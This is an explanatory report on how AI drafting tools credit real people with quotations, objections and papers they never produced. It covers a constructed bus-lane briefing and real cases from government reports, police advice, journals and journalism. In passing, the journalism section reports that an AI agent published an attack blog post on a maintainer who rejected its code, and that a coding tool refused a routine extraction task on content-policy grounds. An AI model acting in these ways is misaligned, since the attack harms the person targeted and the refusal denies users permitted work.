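# Fabricated attributions in AI-drafted briefings: how models credit real people with things they never said, and how reviewers find out

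## What a fabricated attribution is and how it gets into a briefing

An attribution is a statement that a named person or body said, wrote, believes or did something. "The Chamber of Trade opposes the scheme" is an attribution, and so is a quotation with a councillor's name beside it. A fabricated attribution credits a real person or body with something that has no source, such as a letter they never wrote or a remark they never made.

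Fabricated attributions are much older than computers, but AI drafting is a new way for them to get into official papers. Councils, ministries and firms now use AI assistants to turn minutes, letters and emails into briefings, the summaries, slides and reports that someone reads before making a decision. Some of those drafts contain objections that nobody raised. The same problem occurs in journalism. *Did I Really Say That*, in Columbia Journalism Review, is an account by one of eight people whose quotations were made up in a journalist's AI-assisted newsletter.

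### A constructed example: the bus lane

The following case is constructed. The town, its residents and their papers are all inventions.

A town plans a bus lane on its high street, and an officer asks an AI assistant for slides for the committee that will decide. The officer supplies the minutes of a public meeting, one letter and one email. At the meeting Ana Ruiz asked about loading bays, and the minutes show this as a question. They also list Priya Nair as absent. The letter is from Tom Hale, who supports the lane if vans may load before 10 a.m. The email is from the bus operator and contains only a timetable. The town's slide template has a heading, "Objections". The draft comes back with four claims:

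- Ana Ruiz objects to the lane.
- Priya Nair wrote to oppose the lane.
- Tom Hale said, "The lane will kill the high street."
- Tom Hale supports the lane if vans may load before 10 a.m.

Only the last is right, but the other three are easy to believe because every name on the slide is in the town's papers and every view is one that people somewhere have held about a bus lane. For a committee member who has only the slide, the one small clue is that Hale seems to support a lane he expects to ruin the high street.

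### The kinds of error

Five kinds of wrong attribution turn up in drafts like this one.

- An invented quotation: Hale's sentence about the high street, which is not in his letter.
- An invented position or objection: Nair's opposition to the lane, a view that none of the papers contains.
- An invented document, such as a letter, a study or a court ruling: the letter that Nair is supposed to have written.
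- Real words under the wrong name: a slide that gave Hale's 10 a.m. condition to Ruiz.
- A question, condition or hypothetical turned into a stated objection: Ruiz's question about loading bays.

A fabricated attribution, in the strict sense, is an invented quotation, position or document. Real words credited to the wrong person are a misattribution. Ruiz's question turned into an objection through attribution drift, a change in what a source says when a person or a model summarises it. The difference matters when someone looks for the source document, which is the document the claim should rest on. A search for Nair's letter finds nothing, but a search for Ruiz's objection finds Ruiz talking about the right street at the right meeting, and a hurried checker could easily stop there without noticing that Ruiz was asking a question.

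*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversation summaries, makes similar distinctions. Its ten error types include swapped speakers, added remarks that no speaker made, and "changed meaning", which expressly includes rewriting a question as a statement. It also names a form of drift that the bus-lane slide lacks, in which the summary presents what a speaker said as plain fact. If Hale had written that the lane would cost shops a fifth of their trade, a slide reading "The lane will cost shops a fifth of their trade" would have this fault, because it drops the attribution and makes one shopkeeper's guess look like a finding.

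Annotators working with Ramnath and colleagues found that fault in 20.8% of 192 summaries by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model was summarizing chats between one person and an AI assistant, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate for town meetings. The researchers consider the fault acceptable when the stakes are low but a real problem when they are high.

### Why briefings are vulnerable

A briefing is meant to let its readers decide without going through the papers behind it. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *How to brief your minister* tells Australian officials to include only the most important information, because ministers have limited time. For English planning decisions, the Local Government Association's *The essentials* lists what an officer's report should contain, including the number of letters from the public and a summary of the issues they raise. Committee members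 can in theory still read the letters, but the planning lawyer Simon Ricketts, in *Draft planning committee reports*, calls it "a fiction" that any but the most diligent have read and understood all the material. This is a practitioner's impression, and no survey backs it.

A summary may make readers less likely to look further. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people who saw AI summaries of search results were less likely to click on the links. Councillors have stronger reasons to check than people browsing the web, so this is only weak evidence that they would behave the same way.

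In the English case *Regina v Mendip District Council ex parte Fabre* (2000), the judge held that when committee members follow a planning officer's recommendation, the reasonable inference is that they did so for the officer's reasons. A false objection among those reasons can therefore become part of the committee's reasoning. The test for overturning a decision, as Estates Gazette's *Thurston Parish Council v Mid Suffolk District Council* gives it, is whether the report, read fairly and as a whole, materially misled the members on a matter bearing on their decision, and whether the error went uncorrected. An invented objector on a slide with three names is more likely to meet that test than one invented quotation among sixty real objections, which might well not be material.

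Named objectors also have a formal standing that general public unease does not. A bus lane in England would normally need a traffic order, and *The Local Authorities’ Traffic Orders (Procedure) (England and Wales) Regulations 1996* let anyone object to one. The objection must be in writing, state its grounds and arrive in time, and the authority must then consider it unless it is withdrawn. If the order would ban loading at all times, or before 7 a.m., between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. or after 7 p.m., the authority must hold a public inquiry after even one objection that is neither frivolous nor irrelevant and has not been withdrawn. Experimental orders and a few others are exempt from the inquiry requirement.

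Suppose the constructed town is in England and its bus lane comes with a loading ban from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. An officer who trusted the slide would have reason to think the town had to hold an inquiry because of a letter from Nair that does not exist. Ruiz's question would not require an inquiry, since it was spoken and gave no grounds for opposing anything, but the word "objects" on the slide makes it look like a legal objection.

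The opposite mistake is to overlook a real objection. Local Government Lawyer's *Traffic Regulation Order should stand despite council failure to consider objections* (2026) covers a July 2026 High Court judgment against North Somerset Council, which had overlooked two objections to new parking charges. The judge found that the council had breached the 1996 regulations but let the order stand, because the council would have made the same order anyway and the objector had suffered no substantial prejudice.

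### Language models, retrieval and "grounded"

The assistant in the example runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. It adds one, then repeats the calculation with the longer text until the slide is complete. The likelihoods come from patterns in the enormous body of text its developers trained it on. The officer's request and the town's documents are also part of the input, and they shift the likelihoods a great deal, which is why these systems can summarise documents. But no step checks whether a letter from Nair exists, so the model can add a resident's name and an objection under the heading "Objections" just because such text is likely to appear there.

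Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that its sources do not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality, which is correctness about the world, from faithfulness, which is adherence to the text the model received.

Retrieval is a search step before the writing. Software picks the passages from a store of documents that best match the request and places them in the model's input. The model then has relevant text to work from, but it still produces its answer one likely piece at a time. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, says that retrieval can improve accuracy but does not end hallucination.

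A statement is grounded when the documents in the model's input support it. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of meeting assistants, uses the word in this sense. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 on how far its claims are grounded in the transcript, "without fabrication, distortion, or misattribution". The score does not measure whether the transcript itself is correct.

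A statement can therefore be grounded but false, or true but ungrounded. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. Shao recounts that the claim's source was an April Fool's joke. The same thing could happen with the bus-lane papers. If Nair arrived late and the clerk never corrected the attendance list, a slide stating that Nair missed the meeting would be grounded but false. If Nair dislikes the lane and has told only a neighbour, "Nair opposes the lane" would be true but ungrounded, and it would still not belong on the slide. An officer can check whether a statement is grounded by reading the town's own papers, but may have to ring Nair to find out whether it is true.

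### From the meeting to the slide

The draft passes through several stages on its way to the committee, and a wrong attribution can enter at any of them.

Many meeting minutes now begin as a recording, so transcription is often the first step. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, describes how quickly the public sector took up AI transcription that year, and mentions Minute, a British government tool for local authorities. Speech recognition software can add words nobody said as well as get spoken words wrong. The decoder in Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio contains little or nothing, it tends to produce fluent text anyway. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, played one version of Whisper 42 clips of an empty room, and it produced words for 61.9% of them.

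Real meetings gave much lower figures. Of 8,000 clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, Zolkepli kept 235 (2.94%) that had either words where a separate detector found no speech or a long run of repeats. For parliamentary recordings, the figure was 4 in 8,000. A town meeting recorded with one microphone on the table is probably closer to 2.94%. But Whisper's inventions mostly come from a small stock of phrases such as "thank you for watching", which nobody would mistake for a speaker's objection. Ordinary mishearing may do more harm to minutes. Red Tape Recordings, an archive of public meetings, warns that its AI transcripts can include plausible sentences "that were never actually said". In one transcript, the chair of a Minnesota council meeting offers to "entertain emotion to close the meeting".

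Transcription software also has to label each speaker, usually as speaker 1, speaker 2 and so on, and a wrong label attributes real words to the wrong person before any summary is written. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a summarising model can compensate for some errors in wording and in speaker labels. This works when the context shows who was speaking. A remark like "what about the loading bays?" could have come from anyone in the room, so a wrong name on it will probably go uncorrected.

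Retrieval can introduce errors by selecting the wrong document or passage. An assistant with access to the town's whole file store might fetch a letter about last year's cycle lane from a different P. Nair, and the slide would then be based on a real document by the wrong person. Or the search might return the paragraph where Hale complains about deliveries and miss the one where he supports the lane. People make the same mistake. According to Local Government Lawyer, North Somerset had filed the two missing objections under a different traffic order, and the council's witness at first told the court that the man who sent them had not objected.

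Drift happens mostly in summaries, because a summary has to change the words. Khairy and colleagues sorted 1,049 failures by three OpenAI models answering questions about meetings. Overconfident paraphrase was the largest group, at 27.3% of failures, and speaker misattribution made up 16.0%. Their system searched for questions that the models would get wrong, so these percentages describe the failures it found and don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models, had its own characteristic fault of inventing action items, the tasks assigned in a meeting.

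A user of Zoom's AI Companion seems to have seen a case very close to Nair's. In *AI Companion and hallucinations*, a post on the company's forum, roasterboy (2025) reported a summary that assigned a task to someone who had not attended and whose name was nowhere in the transcript. A Zoom employee replied that this can happen when someone at the meeting mentions an absent colleague, which is a sensible explanation in general but does not fit a transcript without the name in it. The report is a single post that nobody else has confirmed.

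Slide templates add pressure to fabricate because they have fields to fill even when there is nothing to report. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly this situation by asking models to summarise what a set of documents said about a subtopic that none of them discussed. The models were told to answer "No insights found" when there was nothing to report. GPT-4o still produced a summary in up to 44% of cases, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%. Both models are long out of date, and current ones may decline more often, but the officer in the example never told the assistant that it could leave "Objections" blank. Slides also have little space. "Hale: supports, if loading before 10" fits on one line, but when the line runs over, the condition is the first thing cut.

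People then edit the draft. One colleague shortens "asked about loading bays" to "concerned about loading", and the next moves the line under "Objections" because concerns seem to belong there. These edits turn Ruiz into an opponent without any involvement from the model. Outsiders may also influence the wording. Ricketts discusses a July 2026 judgment about a planning officer on the Isle of Wight who showed a draft report to the applicant and incorporated some of the applicant's comments. The judge found nothing unfair in this on the facts, and ranked such comments by weight, from corrections of typing errors up to views on the recommendation itself. So someone with an interest in the outcome may lawfully supply the wording of an attribution, and the finished page might not show it.

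The last editor is often somebody who was at the meeting, but an error in the draft may change what that person remembers. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno in which people watched a 25-second animated clip of a road accident and then read a summary of it. When the summary had a detail wrong, their memory of the clip shifted towards the summary. Watching a cartoon is very different from sitting through a two-hour meeting, and nobody has run the experiment on committee papers. Still, an officer who heard Ruiz ask about loading bays, and who then reads on a slide that Ruiz objects, may come to remember an objection. Checking the slide against minutes that the clerk finished before it existed is safer than relying on the officer's memory.

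## Cases in official reports, slides and letters

Errors like those on the bus-lane slide appeared in six real documents from 2025 and 2026: a slide deck for a vaccine committee, a White House health report, a set of grant notices, a consultant's review, a police risk report and a letter to a medical journal. In every case, someone other than the writers caught the error or traced its source. Two of the organisations eventually admitted that AI was involved. The evidence of AI use in the other four documents ranges from strong to weak.

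### The vaccine committee slides

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In June 2025, Lyn Redwood, a former leader of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, was due to give the committee a presentation on thimerosal, a preservative that contains a form of mercury and has been absent from most vaccines for about 25 years. The CDC posted her slides on its website on a Tuesday, two days before the meeting.

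One slide credited Robert Berman, a professor emeritus at the University of California, Davis, with a 2008 paper in *Neurotoxicology* titled "Low-level neonatal thimerosal exposure: Long-term consequences in the brain". According to the slide, the paper had found signs of lasting "neuroimmune effects" in newborn rats. Berman said he had no paper of that title in that journal, Tirrell reported for CNN in *Presentation for CDC advisers appears to cite nonexistent study to support claims*. He did publish a similarly named paper in *Toxicological Sciences* in 2008, but his team had studied mice and found no evidence that thimerosal at vaccine levels affected the behaviours they thought relevant to autism. Berman added that his team had not examined thimerosal's effects in microglia, the brain's immune cells, according to Reuters' *US CDC vaccine presentation cites study that does not exist, author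 says*.

David Boulware, a professor of infectious diseases at the University of Minnesota, was the first to notice the problem. He told CNN that the slide's conclusion seemed "really strong and definitive", so he looked for the paper to check whether its results matched. He couldn't find it. Later that Tuesday, the slides disappeared from the CDC's website and were replaced by a version without the citation. Neither Redwood nor the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, immediately answered CNN's questions.

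Nobody has established whether AI was involved. Landymore, in *CDC Report on Vaccines and Autism Caught Citing Hallucinated Study*, concedes this but considers AI involvement almost certain, because language models often turn a real paper into a similar, made-up one that suits the request. The resemblance to Berman's real paper fits that explanation, but it would also fit a person misremembering the paper or copying a bad reference from another document.

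### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

A month earlier, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, headed by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had published a 73-page report on the causes of chronic illness in American children. The Trump administration presented it as an evidence base for new policy, and Kennedy praised its "gold-standard" science and its more than 500 sources. A week after publication, two journalists reported in NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of those sources did not appear to exist.

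Several of the missing papers had real researchers' names on them. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was listed as first author of a paper in *JAMA Pediatrics* on teenagers' mental health during the pandemic. She studies the subject, but she told NOTUS that neither she nor her colleagues had written that paper. *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* (McDuffie and Benadjaoud, 2025), published by ABC News, reports the same denial. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, denied writing a paper on steroids for asthma and said he had never worked with its other listed authors. A spokesperson for Robert Findling's university said Findling never wrote the article on drug advertising listed under his name. NOTUS could not find an ADHD researcher matching "M. B. Shah", the name on a fourth paper, so that citation may not misrepresent a real person.

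The reporters learned most of this by asking the people named. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, checked the Keyes citation for the fact-checking site PolitiFact without needing to ask her. A search for the title found no such article. The citation's DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher gives an article, led to an error page, and the journal issue it named led to an article with a different title and different authors. When NOTUS searched for Farber's supposed paper, the only result was the MAHA report itself.

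Those searches would not have caught the report's other kind of error, which was misdescribing real papers. The report cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, told NOTUS that it had not covered psychotherapy. Mariana Figueiro said that her study, which the report cited on children's sleep, was of college students. PolitiFact counted seven problem citations, four to papers that did not exist and three that misdescribed real ones. NOTUS counted seven missing papers and described four in detail, probably the same four that PolitiFact counted as nonexistent.

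An HHS spokesperson called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors", and the administration removed the seven references. Some of the changes went well beyond formatting. The original report had cited Farber's supposed paper for the claim that 25 to 40% of mild asthma cases are "overprescribed". The new version gave no figure and mentioned only evidence of overprescription. The sentence about teenagers' anxiety and depression got a new source, a 2024 report from the health research organisation KFF, whose figures of 21% and 17% fall inside the original report's ranges. This is a post-hoc citation, a reference found and added after the sentence was written. The sentence was about right, which may be why nobody had questioned it. NOTUS later reported fresh errors in the updated version.

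The White House press secretary referred a question about whether AI had been used to HHS, which did not reply to PolitiFact. The Washington Post reported stronger evidence in *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. Some of the report's web links contained a tag that ChatGPT users have seen in its output, and at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. The tag makes it very likely that someone used ChatGPT to gather some of the references. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the Keyes paper, although that is the obvious guess.

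### The 2026 grant notices

HHS had the same trouble a year later, in June 2026, when it issued new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The notices required every grantee to teach "body literacy", a clear understanding of how a healthy body works. Seven footnotes supported the idea, and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) itemises them. Two of the footnotes cited papers that do not exist. Three credited real authors with articles that the named journals never published. The articles' titles were close to those of articles the same authors had published elsewhere. Nobody challenged the remaining two footnotes.

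Kate Talmor, an attorney for the counties and organisations suing HHS over the notices, looked up every citation and reported the results in a sworn declaration. She also found the real articles that HHS might have meant and checked what they were about, but they did not support HHS's claims. One covered sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, while the claim was about how adolescents make sexual decisions.

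In August 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His suggestion that AI was involved is an inference from the pattern of errors. Crosscheck found no notice of appeal on the court's docket at the start of September.

Crosscheck writes at one point that five of the seven footnotes "were not real", but its own list has only two invented papers. The other three footnotes cite real authors' work but get its details and conclusions wrong. Crosscheck's explanation of why the errors occurred where they did is persuasive, though. Congress reserved three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches already proven to work, while HHS admitted in its notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. Someone therefore had to find research to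 support a requirement that had little evidence behind it. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told PolitiFact that models are especially likely to invent references when a user asks for support for a specific point and no exact match exists.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system behind automated penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth A$440,000, and the final report was dated 4 July 2025. This case is the best documented of the six because the department later released much of the correspondence.

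The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, with two books she never wrote. It cited one of them in six footnotes, each with its own page numbers. It also credited Carolyn Adams with a law journal article that does not exist. Terry Carney had written an article in the journal and issue that the report cited, but under a different title. A journalist told the department that Carney's argument ran against the recommendation it was supposed to support, which Deloitte disputed. The report also attributed a speech to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", who seems to be a combination of two people, a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

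The worst error was a fabricated quotation from a judge. According to the report, "Justice Davis" had ruled in *Amato v Commonwealth* that a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The judge's name is Davies, and her orders do not contain the quotation. The report placed it in paragraphs 25 and 26, which do not exist, and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. Any of these details would have exposed the quotation as false to anyone who opened the court's orders.

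Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, started with the Crawford book. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he had never heard of it and that the title sounded "preposterous" for someone in Crawford's field. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press. An *Australian Financial Review* journalist then presented the department with a list of them and later asked about the judge's words.

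The department had looked at the footnotes before publication. An email of 1 July 2025, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), lists twelve corrections for Deloitte to make. Nine were about broken web links and three about page numbers. A check for broken links could not have found the Crawford books, because their footnotes had no links.

After the journalist's questions, the department marked each footnote "Accurate" or "Review required". It could not find the source for about twenty entries for the final report. Some of these may be real documents that have gone offline, such as a government factsheet from 2020. The department's notes are mostly about whether a source exists and whether its title, date and authors are right, so "Accurate" does not necessarily mean that the source supports the sentence citing it.

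The same table shows how unreliable it is to guess which work a false reference was meant to cite. The department's staff decided that the second Crawford book was her 2017 work on the Australian Constitution under the wrong title, but Deloitte replaced it with a 2020 collection she had co-edited. Both books are real, but neither correction is evidence that whoever drafted the footnote had read either one.

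Deloitte first told the department, on 22 August, that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. On 26 September it acknowledged that the summary of the Amato case in the body of the report also contained errors. It maintained throughout that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Deloitte agreed to refund the final payment of A$97,587.11 at the department's request. Its chief executive then apologised in a letter, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). A further corrected version replaced the report in February 2026 (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

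Deloitte first admitted its use of AI to the finance department. According to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte said in a letter of 2 September that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. The employment department replied that nobody had told it this. It had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. The revised report did disclose the use of AI, but Deloitte said in its covering letter that this disclosure was about the agreed technical work. A member of the public reading the disclosure could easily have missed that Deloitte had also used AI for the citations.

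### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended to a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which assesses plans for public events, that no visiting fans should attend a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force's written risk report referred to an earlier UK match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Like an invented letter, this gave the group a false precedent, although it attributed an action to two clubs rather than words to a person.

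The Home Secretary had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the advice, and the chief inspector reported to her in a letter dated 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the inspectorate found eight inaccuracies. A list of past fixtures would have shown that the West Ham match never took place, but the inspectors had to interview people to learn where the claim came from. One interviewee told them that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it an "AI hallucination", according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*.

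Nothing in the published findings connects the force's exaggerated claims about Amsterdam to AI, and they look more like attribution drift between people. Maccabi fans had clashed with locals there in November 2024, and the inspectorate found that the force had "greatly" exaggerated the trouble and overstated the number of Dutch police deployed. Officers said this information had come from the Dutch police. West Midlands Police's *CC Letter to Sarah Jones MP* (2025) replies to a minister's questions about the claims and was written before the force had admitted using Copilot. The exaggeration could have been introduced in a conversation, in somebody's notes or in the drafting.

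News coverage sometimes gave AI a larger role than this. *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) opens with false intelligence from AI, but the inspectorate's main explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new information as support for what one already believes. That would help explain why nobody checked something as easy to check as a football result.

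The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He gave the inspectors the same denial, and if they had accepted it, the case would have been recorded as one that did not involve AI. He later apologised to the MPs in a letter, reported in Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*, and said that the match had come from Copilot. He retired two days after the inspectorate's letter, and Morris (2026) reported in the *Coventry Observer* that the local police commissioner had referred him to the police conduct watchdog. His successor apologised for the force's failings.

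### The malaria letter

Medical journals publish letters from readers who object to a paper, and editors commonly send these letters to the paper's authors for a reply. In 2025 Carlos Chaccour, a physician and scientist at the University of Navarra, and the statistician Matthew Rudd published a paper on malaria control in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two days later an editor sent them a letter that raised "robust objections".

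The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications* describes a letter objecting to a study of the drug ivermectin. According to the letter, the researchers had overlooked an important paper showing that mosquitoes become resistant to ivermectin. The letter also cited another paper as showing that the drug had failed to control malaria. Both papers were by Chaccour, and neither contained the finding attributed to it.

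Of the six cases, this one is most like Tom Hale's, in which a supporter's name appears on the bus-lane slide beside a damaging statement he never made. It would also have been the hardest for an outsider to catch with a quick search, because the papers were real and had the right author. A reader would have had to open them and know enough about malaria to see that the findings were missing. Chaccour recognised the problem because he had written the papers. The journal did not publish the letter.

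The claim that AI wrote the letter is an inference. Its last author, a physician in Qatar, had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, on 58 topics. Chaccour's team ran 81 of them through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text, and the average score was 80 out of 100, according to Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025). The 74 letters used for comparison, which another prolific writer had published in the late 2000s, all scored zero. Recent letters by people who write in English as a second language would have been a better comparison, because some of them use AI only to tidy their prose. The physician had declared AI use in 13 of the 81 letters.

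Chaccour and Rudd then looked at the wider pattern in *Robot pen pals* (Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, 2025), using the records of more than 730,000 letters published since 2005. The team found a group of authors who had jumped from the least productive to the most productive in 2023–25, after ChatGPT appeared. According to *Science*, these authors were 3% of active letter writers in those years and produced 22% of the letters, nearly 23,000 in all. The timing suggests that AI made it easier to write letters in bulk. The team did not check what each letter cited, so the study doesn't estimate how many misrepresent somebody's work.

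Seth Leopold, who edits *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, told *Science* that his journal received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any earlier full year, and that a detector flagged 21 of them. When software flags a submission, he and his colleagues now ask the author for a verifiable quotation from each cited source that supports the claim. This is more work for a small staff, but it would probably have stopped the malaria letter, because its writer could not have found a passage in Chaccour's papers that said what the letter claimed.

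### Is there a real Priya Nair?

No published case appears to involve an AI-drafted slide or summary that credited a named person with an objection they never made. The Zoom user's unconfirmed report comes closest, but it was about a task rather than an objection. In most of the cases above, the error made a document's argument seem better supported than it was. Keyes, Berman and Crawford were all listed as authorities for claims that somebody else wanted to make.

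This may partly reflect how people use AI, since writers often ask for sources that agree with them. But an invented objection would also be much harder to discover. Organisations seldom publish internal briefings, and meeting summaries usually have no footnotes. Anyone can search for the title of an invented paper, but to discover that Nair never wrote to the council, somebody has to search the council's correspondence or ask her, and she may never see the slide.

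Governments may remove names from the papers they release. The Australian department blacked out many names in the Deloitte correspondence, mostly under an exemption that protects personal privacy. If one of those emails had credited a member of the public with an invented complaint, a reader might have seen the complaint but had no way to know whom to ask about it.

### What the cases can be used for

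These cases are good evidence that fabricated attributions get past the people who are supposed to check them, including staff at a large consultancy and a national health department. The people who found them didn't need special software. Boulware looked up a claim because it seemed too strong, Rudge knew the supposed author's field, and the NOTUS reporters wrote to the researchers.

These cases don't show how often AI-drafted reports contain invented sources. Nobody knows how many reports government departments drafted with AI in 2025, or how many of those had sound references. The cases that became public are also an unusual sample, because their subjects already drew scrutiny. Vaccines, Kennedy's health policy and the ban on Maccabi fans were in the news, and opponents of the grant notices had lawyers. A report on a less contested subject, such as drainage, might contain just as many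 invented sources without any reader having a reason to check them.

The errors in these cases are also mostly invented papers and books. Hardly any resemble the Ruiz case, where a question became an objection. A false title is much easier for an outsider to catch than a changed statement, so these cases don't show that such changes are rare in AI drafts. Estimating how common any of these errors is would require checking a whole set of documents, chosen before anyone knew which of them were wrong.

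## Cases in journalism, books and court filings

Most of the organisations behind the official documents said little about how the errors happened. Journalists, authors and lawyers often have to say more, because their readers expect an explanation and a judge can demand one under oath. Their accounts show how a false quotation got from the AI tool to the finished page, although some steps are supported only by the writer's own account.

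### A paraphrase in a reporter's notes

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He had rejected code from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and a blog post attacking him had then appeared under the agent's name. He described the episode on his own blog, and the Ars article attributed quotations to him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh objected that he had never written them and that Ars had not contacted him.

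In one of the quotes, he supposedly warned that AI agents could "generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cites another, about "the boundary between human intent and machine output". Neither appears on his blog, though both are plausible things for a man in his position to say.

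Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who wrote the article with Kyle Orland, took the blame in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* gives in full. He had COVID and was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. By his account, it refused on content policy grounds because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and came away with a paraphrase of the post that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He did not check his notes against the blog before using them, and Orland trusted him to have the quotations right.

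Edwards probably mistook the paraphrase for a quotation when he returned to his notes, because he had meant that part of his outline to hold verbatim passages. Aftermath points out that the post was only a couple of pages long, so checking it would have taken minutes.

Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI crawlers, guessed instead that the reporters had asked ChatGPT for quotations and that it had made some up when it couldn't open the page. Techdirt also mentions the block in explaining why the first tool failed. By Edwards's account, ChatGPT had the whole post in its input and reworded it. His version is the better evidence because he was there and Shambaugh was guessing, but Edwards's statement doesn't include the ChatGPT conversation, and both of the sentences above are general enough to fit either explanation.

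Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) called the article "a serious failure of our standards" and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site already had a written policy against publishing unlabelled AI material. It later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

### Quotations from a summary

Edwards made his mistake in a single article, but Peter Vandermeersch published false quotations for months. Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and run the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis. From October 2025 he wrote a newsletter as the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow. In one of the first issues, according to The Irish Times (2026), he warned that language models put "the future of truth itself" at stake.

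In March 2026 NRC published an investigation of Vandermeersch's newsletter by Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist. In 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts, he had found quotations that did not appear in the publications Vandermeersch cited. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that there were dozens of these quotations, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never said the words. The figure of 15 counts posts, so it doesn't show what share of all his quotations was false. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026).

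In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch says he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook to summarise reports, then wrote from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He says that he put words into people's mouths when he should have presented them as paraphrases, and that some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation. He also admits that he had realised months earlier that some of the quotations were wrong and had left them uncorrected.

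His explanation is believable but doesn't fit all the evidence. Summaries of reports often contain sentences such as "Smith argues that", which become quotations if someone adds quotation marks. But one post credited eight people with remarks from a *Columbia Journalism Review* issue on the future of journalism, and the magazine says that none of them appeared in it, so an accurate summary could not have attributed any remarks to them. Perhaps a tool added well-known commentators who often speak on the subject, but Vandermeersch doesn't say which tool produced which quotation, and he published none of the summaries with his apology.

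The *Columbia Journalism Review* writer, one of the eight, couldn't rule out the quotation from memory and spent some time looking for where they might have said it. Google's AI Overview led the writer to someone else's speech, which quoted the writer on a different matter. People who speak in public every week can't be sure of everything they have said, so they may need to do some research before they can honestly deny a quotation.

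The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as if it were a quotation from him, according to *AI in journalism*, Tobitt's (2026) running list of such incidents. The summary may have described his views fairly, but he had not used those words.

### A book that five rounds of editing did not save

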